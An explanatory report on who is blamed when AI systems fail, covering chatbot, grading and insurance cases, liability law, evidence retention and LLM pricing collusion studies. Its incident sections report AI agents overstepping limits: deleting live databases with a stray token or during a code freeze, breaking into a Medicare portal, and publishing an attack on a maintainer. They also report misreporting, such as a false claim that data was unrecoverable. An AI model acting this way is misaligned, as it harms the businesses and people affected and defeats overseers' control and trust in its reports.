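An organization that only uses software loses much less by blaming it than a developer does, because the developer is admitting to a fault in something it sells. The consumer experiments described earlier suggest that blaming the software can work. In several well-known cases, documents later showed how much of the harm came from the organization's own choices.

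### Air Canada's chatbot

The most cited example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630 and applied within a week, but the airline would not pay.

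An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still fought the claim, arguing that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to Air Canada, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

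The chatbot produced one wrong statement. Air Canada chose to publish it alongside a page that contradicted it, and then to hold the customer to the page. The tribunal had no evidence of why the chatbot was wrong, but still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it before the release of ChatGPT, so it may have been a simple scripted program.

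That made no difference to the result, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that previously covered pre-programmed tools. The decision has limited value for disputes between developers and deployers, since no chatbot supplier took part and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

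Air Canada also weakened its case by producing little evidence. It relied on contract terms that it never submitted, and it offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's. With test results and a history of corrections, the airline could at least have argued that it had been careful.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government canceled A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places in England. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to adjust the grades. About 39% of the results, published on August 13, were lower than the teachers' grades. Four days later the government let students keep the teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told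 a school later that month that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed the students' results.

For larger classes, the core of the calculation was simple:

Predicted share at a grade = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade in the subject. The term q is the share of this year's class expected to get it, based on national data and the students' earlier exam results, and p is the equivalent expected share for the previous classes. The proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available is r.

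Suppose 10% of a school's recent chemistry students had earned the top grade, national data predicted 12% for this year's class and 9% for the earlier ones, and 80% of this year's students had earlier results. The model would predict 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 9) = 12.4%. In a class of 25, that is about three top grades. They would go to the three students the teachers had ranked highest, however good the fourth student's work was.

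Ofqual's model worked as officials had designed it. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Teachers' own grades would have put about 38% of entries at A or above, up from about 25% in 2019, so meeting the target meant lowering many of them. Officials also chose to use each school's past results, which penalized strong students at schools that had done badly. For very small classes, which are more common in private schools, they relied on teachers' grades.

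That September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that the education secretary had then decided on calculated grades. Taylor accepted that Ofqual had been wrong to think the public would tolerate them. His account served Ofqual's interests too, but the published instruction supports the main point that ministers set the target.

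### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The litigation over nH Predict reverses the usual positions, because the plaintiffs, not the company, blame the algorithm. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing home. It came from naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, which sells private plans under Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the tool in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for care. UnitedHealth answered that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps guide staff and families.

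Here the plaintiffs say the algorithm did it and the company says people did, so the plaintiffs have to show that the human decision was a formality. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the tool's predictions, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If that report is right, the company's target turned the software's estimate into something close to a decision.

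The lawsuit also alleges that the tool has an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. That figure is weak evidence about the tool, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It is better evidence of a lack of review, since the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On their figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980.

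In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without reviewing the medical decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the case moved to discovery.

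### Amazon's Kiro

Amazon both sells and uses Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Amazon employees told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent make changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

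Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to the company, the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs in one region, and it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

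In the terms used here, Amazon's diagnosis was misconfiguration. Amazon chose the permissions and chose not to require a second reviewer. But the agent, Kiro, reportedly decided to delete the environment, and Amazon's statement didn't explain why. Narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption whether or not Kiro is unusually prone to deleting things. Repeating the task in a copy of the system with Kiro, other agents and experienced engineers could show whether it is.

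If Amazon calls a deletion in its own systems "user error" because of excessive permissions, a customer whose Kiro agent deletes a database can expect the same explanation.

### Whether blame follows the stake

In all four cases, the organization's account drew attention away from whatever would have damaged it most. Air Canada, which did not sell chatbots, tried to disclaim responsibility for its own. Johnson, who led the government that had set the grading target, blamed the calculation. UnitedHealth had promised that clinicians would decide, so it stressed the role of people. Amazon, which had a coding agent to sell, did the same.

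These four cases are suggestive, but they were chosen because their explanations became controversial, so they can't establish a rule. A motive is also easy to find afterward. If Amazon had blamed Kiro, a critic could have said the company was protecting its engineers' reputation. A fairer test would compare how one company explains similar failures involving its own software and software from a competitor. A self-interested explanation can also be correct. The outage may well have required the excessive permissions Amazon described.

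### California's AB 316

California has responded by prohibiting one version of the excuse. Under AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

It leaves most other arguments available. In the example of the refrigeration agent that switched off compressors and falsified the temperature log, they would work roughly like this:

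| Argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own, so no company is responsible | Barred |
| The medicines had already spoiled before the agent switched anything off | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would falsify a log | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The developer's training rewarded false logs, or the warehouse muted the alarm | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
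| The drugmaker agreed in its storage contract to bear this loss | Allowed, as a separate defense |

AB 316 doesn't impose liability on anyone who would otherwise have had no duty. A plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong. A defendant can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but the provision in the third row lets it use much of the same evidence to argue that the agent's behavior was unforeseeable. The law mainly stops the companies from jointly blaming the software and leaving the victim with nobody to sue, though they can still blame each other.

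### Ferguson's case against "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wants regulators to take a similar approach without a new law. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He argued that people don't treat a tool as the problem when it has only followed its user's orders. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) notes that these were conference remarks, not a rule.

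Ferguson also claimed that where companies had described systems escaping human control, audit trails later showed the systems doing what someone had told them to do. This is only loosely true of the developers' incidents in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's models were pursuing an assigned goal when they broke into real companies, but nobody had told them to target those companies.

An audit trail is also likely to make instructions look like the cause, because it records them in full but contains nothing about training. In the example of the debt collector that invented a court hearing, the trail would show the lender's recovery target but not whether the developer's training had rewarded false threats.

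Treating AI as a tool can protect developers as well as expose them to liability. In 2024 Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented when the agency penalized Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson's position was that a company supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, observing that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. But Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, brought on the same day as the Rytr case, for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. A developer could therefore face a deception claim if it advertises that its agent reliably follows instructions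 when its own tests show otherwise.

Tracing liability to an instruction works less well for laws that require intent. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony that US hacking laws fit agents badly. The main one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. If an agent is only a tool, it has no intent of its own, and a user who asked for something harmless didn't intend a break-in either, so the law may not apply to anyone.

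### When the model did depart from its instructions

The best objection to Ferguson's view is that models sometimes break clear rules. A coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a live database despite explicit safety rules, though Brinsa notes that it never exceeded its access. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder of which systems were in scope usually failed to stop Claude Mythos 5 if the reminder came three turns earlier. An organization that says "we told it not to" may be telling the truth, and its statement may be the first sign of a fault that affects every other customer.

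A rule that made the instructing company pay regardless would give it much less reason to look for such a fault. Suppose the warehouse owes $10 million for the spoiled medicines whatever an investigation finds, and its contract caps its recovery from the developer at $300,000. If it has an even chance of proving that the model was at fault, an investigation would recover at most $150,000 on average. The warehouse might still investigate to prevent another loss, but replacing the model could be cheaper than finding out what was wrong with it. The developer, facing little liability, would also have less reason to look.

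Letting the warehouse escape liability by blaming the model would be worse, because the warehouse would have more reason to allege misalignment and less reason to check its alarms. It would be better to hold the warehouse liable to the drugmaker but let it recover a meaningful share of the damages from the developer if it can prove that it gave the model a clear instruction and the model did not follow it. The warehouse would need to have kept the transcript to prove this. AB 316 permits this arrangement because it allows evidence of another party's fault, but a contract can still limit how much the warehouse recovers.

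Small claims will rarely justify the work of tracing a chatbot's error to its source. Moffatt got a refund without anyone having to find out where the chatbot's 90-day rule came from. An Air Canada employee had said only that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

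## AI agent failures where no single company holds all the evidence

An agent leaves records at every company whose software it uses. The developer, the toolmaker, the deployer and any cloud host each decide how long to keep their own. A warehouse that wants the developer to share the cost of spoiled medicine has to prove what the agent received and did, but it may hold only part of that record. An outsider harmed by the agent usually starts with only its own server logs.

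### Who holds which records

| Evidence | Usual holder | How long it usually lasts | What it can help confirm or rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Developer | Until the developer deletes it | Misalignment, by rerunning the case |
| Training records | Developer | As long as the developer chooses | Misalignment, and flawed incentives in training |
| Inputs, outputs and full written reasoning | Developer, unless its contract rules out storage | Often 30 days or less, longer if flagged for abuse | Whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule |
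| System instructions and orchestration logs (which tools the agent called, and in what order) | Toolmaker | Varies by product and plan | Flawed incentives, and whether any rule covered the act |
| Targets and business records | Deployer | Often years | Flawed incentives |
| Permissions and filter settings | Deployer | Often only the current setting, unless the deployer logs changes | Misconfiguration |
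| Commands received, access tokens and backups | Cloud host | Days to months | Misconfiguration, and what the agent really deleted |
| Server logs | Injured party | Weeks to a year or more | What the agent did, but rarely why |

The evidence in the third row matters most for telling a mistake from misalignment, and it is among the first to disappear. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept business customers' API requests and the model's replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could get *zero data retention*, under which the developer stores neither the request nor the reply. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms. After an incident, though, the developer can truthfully say that it has no record to examine or to compare with the customer's.

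Many developers also show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so even a careful deployer may never have had the full version. The model itself is more likely to be preserved. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not require it to let outsiders run them.

Deployers often keep poor logs. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 business leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note, which found that 31% of organizations let agents work under a human user's identity and 68% cannot reliably tell agents from people in their logs. Security vendors that sell remedies for the problem sponsored most of this research, so the exact percentages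 deserve little weight.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud host Railway stored the database, so four companies held parts of the evidence.

The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when a credential failed. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a Railway storage volume that turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains and says he had no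 idea it could delete anything.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that had not worked. He had paid for the most expensive model and written safety rules into the project, and he could not see what more a customer should have done. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because it had carried out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation. He said he would write about Anthropic's responsibility separately.

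Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes a later statement in which he attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token and acknowledged that the agent had used an old route into Railway's systems that lacked the usual delay before a deletion. The company's blog post, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, while one made by direct command took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to direct commands.

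Crane and Railway still disagreed on several facts that records could settle:

| Point | Crane's post | Railway's account | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the token | Every token has full power | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious | The setup screen as it was when Crane created the token |
| Backups | Deleted along with the volume | Only looked unavailable, and separate offsite copies survived | Railway's storage logs |
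| Lost data | Three months of bookings missing | The customer has all its data back | PocketOS's restored database |

Crane wrote his post before the recovery and later confirmed that Railway had restored the data, but The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap remained. Railway holds the records for the first two rows, which bear on its own share of the blame.

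The Deep Dive also reported that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement. These two companies were the best placed to explain why the agent chose to delete something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, which lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers, nevertheless includes an automated classification of the AI as the main cause. At least two of the three news reports behind the entry relay Crane's post.

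### What the agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the conversation, and that explanation may not match what drove the action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can tell users what they want to hear. Crane had just lost his database, so the agent could probably infer what answer he wanted.

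Some parts of the confession can be checked without relying on the agent's honesty. The transcript would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules.

One of those rules, as the agent quoted it, bans destructive git commands, which act on the history of a project's code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent sensibly reasoned that the ban should apply because deleting a volume is even worse, but Cursor could answer that nobody wrote the rule for this situation. A second rule, against guessing, fits the case better.

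The hardest part to verify is the agent's claim that it believed the volume belonged to staging. Anything it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of that belief than an apology written afterward. If the claim is true, it favors Anthropic, because an agent that did not know it was destroying live data was careless rather than deliberately harmful. Read literally, the confession is mostly an admission of a mistake, though headlines treated it as an admission of guilt.

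PocketOS could test part of this by rerunning Opus 4.6 from just before it searched for a token, using a simulated version of Railway. If the agent stopped when given a rule that expressly covered cloud storage, poor wording would be a good explanation. If it went ahead despite that rule and other models did not, Anthropic's training would become more suspect. An exact rerun would also need Cursor's full instructions and orchestration logs. At the time, Cursor offered a privacy mode in which model suppliers agreed not to store customers' code, so Anthropic may have had no transcript if PocketOS had turned it on.

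### Replit's deletion in July 2025

In a similar incident nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build apps by describing them, deleted a live database of business contacts used by the software investor Jason Lemkin's app. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using its database as well as its agent, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Apart from the underlying model, Replit therefore controlled nearly everything that PocketOS, Cursor and Railway controlled separately.

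Replit also accepted fault more readily. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, Fortune (2025) reported. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit had no other company's token system to blame, though a public complaint from a well-known investor may have mattered just as much.

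This agent also confessed. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been using it for nine days. It also told him that the database could not be restored, but his posts in LatestLY show that he tried anyway and succeeded. The agent was wrong about a part of its own failure that the user could easily check, which is a good reason not to rely on the PocketOS confession for claims that can't be verified.

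### The Medicare portal breach

Crane knew about his loss almost immediately and contacted Railway within ten minutes, but an organization may not notice at all when another company's agent breaks into its systems. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

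Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, 84 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15, but the prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after the email arrived.

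OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in that first email. Services Australia did not contact the company for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The government's complaints about the late notice were fair, but it also took 12 days to ask for the evidence.

The agency could check some of OpenAI's claims itself. Its specialists confirmed that the weakness existed. If its server logs went back far enough, they would show what the agent had requested and whether it had left files behind. A server that deletes logs after 90 days would have lost the record of the breach on September 16, six days after the email and six days before the agency asked OpenAI for details.

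Only OpenAI had the records showing what it had told the agent to do, whether the agent's reasoning showed that it knew the data was off limits, and why it was running without the usual safeguards, so Australia could not check any of these. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson told the BBC that OpenAI had found the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity". That wording suggests the model was at fault, but without the transcript Australia could not tell how much the task or the missing safeguards had contributed.

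OpenAI's own accounts also differed in detail. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the agent had written files to a server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. But the company's email two weeks before Albanese's statement had said that the model created and read back "a small test file". Anyone relying on the public account would have thought that his claim rested only on the government's investigation.

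OpenAI apologized and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In November the government published 18 recommendations from its own review but withheld the findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026), so the public cannot check the government's diagnosis either.

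### An operator who denied giving the order

Someone who runs an agent alone can scatter the evidence even further. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the post or reading the post before it was published. The operator had switched among models from several developers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

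The operator shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Even if the operator's denial is true, those instructions make an aggressive response less surprising. But Shambaugh could not tell whether the file was complete or whether the operator had typed something more specific that day. A developer could have searched its records for the text of the post only if it still had those records and someone had first identified the model that wrote it.

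### Proposals for keeping better logs

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep logs. Its six-month minimum would cover an 84-day delay, but the duty does not apply yet and is limited to high-risk systems, which probably exclude an ordinary coding agent such as Cursor. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep safety test results for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. Those records could help establish what a developer knew, but they would not include a customer's transcript.

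OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to record what their software does, has added formats for AI agents that leave out the text of prompts and replies by default. A deployer that keeps the default can see that an agent called a tool at 3:04, but not what the agent had read just before. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on how to identify agents and log their actions in a form that nobody can secretly alter. Jai Dargan, whose company sells identity software, told Stojan that such a record has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, since an agent may be able to edit records of its own actions.

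The main objection to keeping full transcripts is privacy. A transcript can include every customer file and private message that the agent opened, and EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. OpenAI cited privacy in 2025 when a US court ordered it to preserve chats that users had deleted. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A toolmaker's instructions are part of what it sells, and in 2024 OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its models' raw reasoning.

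These objections are much weaker for records of basic facts, such as which model version was running, who had authorized the agent, what its token allowed and when someone changed a setting. Companies could keep those records for years with little loss of privacy, and they would settle some of the dispute between Crane and Railway. They would not show whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong, because that requires the text.

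A company could delete the text after 30 days unless someone reported an incident, but OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. Or the deployer could keep the text while the developer kept only a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The developer could then confirm years later that the deployer's copy was genuine, without having stored a customer's files. A zero-retention contract would have to allow the developer to keep the hash, and the hash would not help if the deployer had deleted the text.

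## Pricing algorithms: whether the software or the firms collude

Many companies let software set or recommend their prices. If rivals' prices then rise together, each price may still look ordinary on its own. The firms can say that the software chose the price, while the vendor can answer that its clients were free to ignore its recommendations.

### Three ways software can raise prices

| Mechanism | What connects the firms | Whom it implicates |
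|---|---|---|
| Firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the deal | An agreement between people | The firms and the people who agreed, and a toolmaker that knowingly helped |
| Competitors use one vendor's tool, which may pool their private data | The vendor | The vendor, and clients that understood how it would use their data |
| Separate systems each learn to keep prices high | Only the prices that all of them can see | Possibly nobody under federal law, although deployers set the goal and developers trained the models |

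Collusion is easiest to judge when competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors and writing code to put the agreed prices into effect.

Economists call the third mechanism *tacit collusion*. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. One cuts its price and earns €1,600 that day, but the other retaliates with three days of low prices, during which each station earns €600 a day. The first station gains €600 from the cut and then loses €1,200, so neither station has a reason to try it again. Pricing software strengthens the threat of retaliation because it can lower a station's price within minutes of a rival's cut, before the cut has earned much.

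### Simulated sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn this without help. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each estimate covers one possible price in one situation, such as the prices both sellers charged last time. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the price it chose:

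New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. Because the formula includes future profit, the program gradually lowers the value it estimates for a price cut that provokes retaliation.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. On a scale from 0% for competitive profit to 100% for monopoly profit, two sellers averaged about 85%, three sellers 64% and four sellers 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

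The retaliation is important evidence because high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory of past prices also kept prices high. They could not retaliate, so they had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

The main weakness of the 2020 experiment is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, although prices began rising much earlier. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) tested a somewhat more realistic setting and found that Q-learning programs can still sustain high profits when demand fluctuates and they can observe the changes.

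### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need that long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. It could leave notes for itself but could not contact the other agent. Each agent's instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

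The researchers compared two endings to these instructions. One told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each ending, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability ending led to substantially higher ones, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. Agents given the profitability ending still said yes in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether undercutting a rival usually sells more.

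The researchers later tried other instructions and a newer model. For a product that costs $1 to make, the results were:

| Setting | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same reminder, told to prefer earlier profit | $1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to protect profitability | $1.79 | 27.2 |
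| One monopolist controlling both firms | $1.92 | 33.8 |

The instruction in the third row made almost no difference, which is surprising because a seller that cares less about the future should worry less about retaliation and cut prices more readily. Those agents' notes were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

To test whether the written reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the notes did affect prices, although the researchers also erased the agent's other notes in each test.

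A developer could cite these results to blame the deployer's wording, but telling an agent to protect profitability is an ordinary business instruction. A careful merchant might not learn of the risk even by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. The researchers could not identify what in the training led the models to avoid price wars. Follow-up work by some of the same researchers found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's and Google's models too, so a deployer would have trouble arguing that it had simply bought a bad model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all supported the original research, which makes its unflattering result a little more credible.

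*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggests that deployers could curb collusion by telling their agents to avoid it. In its experiments, a simple instruction to do so lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05 for a product that cost sellers about $1, well below the competitive benchmark. A company earns almost nothing at that price, so it has a commercial reason to leave the instruction out. Collusion was also weaker when the agents differed, so rivals that use the same model with similar instructions may pose a greater risk than rivals whose models and instructions differ.

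### Margins at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

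The researchers looked at how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and the weather. If at least two of these four patterns shifted sharply within four weeks, they counted the station as having adopted pricing software. About 20% of stations qualified. Because stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that affect profit, the researchers used adoption across the station's brand to estimate the effect of the software itself.

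Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. An earlier draft put these figures at 9% and 28%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The effect on margins was much stronger where stations had competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. Better demand forecasting could also raise margins, but it should help stations with no nearby rivals too. In markets where every station adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations.

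The study cannot show whether competing stations bought the same product. If they did, the vendor might have connected them, but if they bought different products, the systems may have learned separately. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software, which would help distinguish these possibilities. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any brand or software firm in the study.

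### Why "the algorithm chose the price" can be a defense

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It does not prohibit high prices or a firm's independent decision to match a rival's prices. A firm that says its algorithm chose the price is therefore denying any agreement with its competitors. California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but the plaintiff still has to prove the agreement.

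When competitors use the same vendor's pricing software, the legal question is whether they agreed with one another or only bought the same product. Courts treat price-fixing among competitors as illegal *per se*, without requiring proof that it harmed competition. They usually judge a contract between a vendor and a client under the *rule of reason*, which does require that proof.

Daniel Glad, who leads the US Justice Department's criminal antitrust section, described its approach in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Competitors may have made an agreement if they understood that their private data would help set each other's prices and took part on that understanding. Glad said that "The model did it" is not compliance, and that intent depends on what people knew when they contributed to the system and relied on it.

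Glad also suggested that a language model could become the link between competitors if its developer trained it on their confidential data. That would implicate the developer, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally rule out such training unless the customer agrees.

Comparative fault has no role in these cases. Federal antitrust law triples the damages and lets a plaintiff collect the full amount from any member of the conspiracy, who cannot then recover a share from the others. A landlord therefore cannot reduce its liability by shifting some of the blame to its software vendor, and must either defeat the claim that there was an agreement or settle.

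### RealPage, Cendyn and Yardi

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, alleging that the landlords used the software to raise rents together. RealPage said that clients were free to reject its recommendations and rejected them far more often than the plaintiffs alleged. The landlords that settled deny wrongdoing. If the landlords also say that they only followed the software's advice, then by the two accounts combined, nobody decided to fix prices.

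In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main claims proceed under the rule of reason. The parties later settled for $359,925,000, and the landlords agreed to change some business practices. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court had approved the settlements by mid-October. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court never decided who was right. The renters could therefore recover money without a finding on whether the landlords had colluded or the software had produced the high rents by itself.

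The Justice Department settled its own civil case against RealPage in November 2025. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least 12 months old, may not report rental prices for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms target the sharing of current private data and leave the company free to sell pricing software. RealPage must also help the government in its case against the landlords.

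State and local governments have brought their own claims against landlords. Blackstone's LivCor agreed to pay $7 million in a settlement with nine states (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two other landlords agreed to pay a total of $9.3 million in the District of Columbia's RealPage case (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

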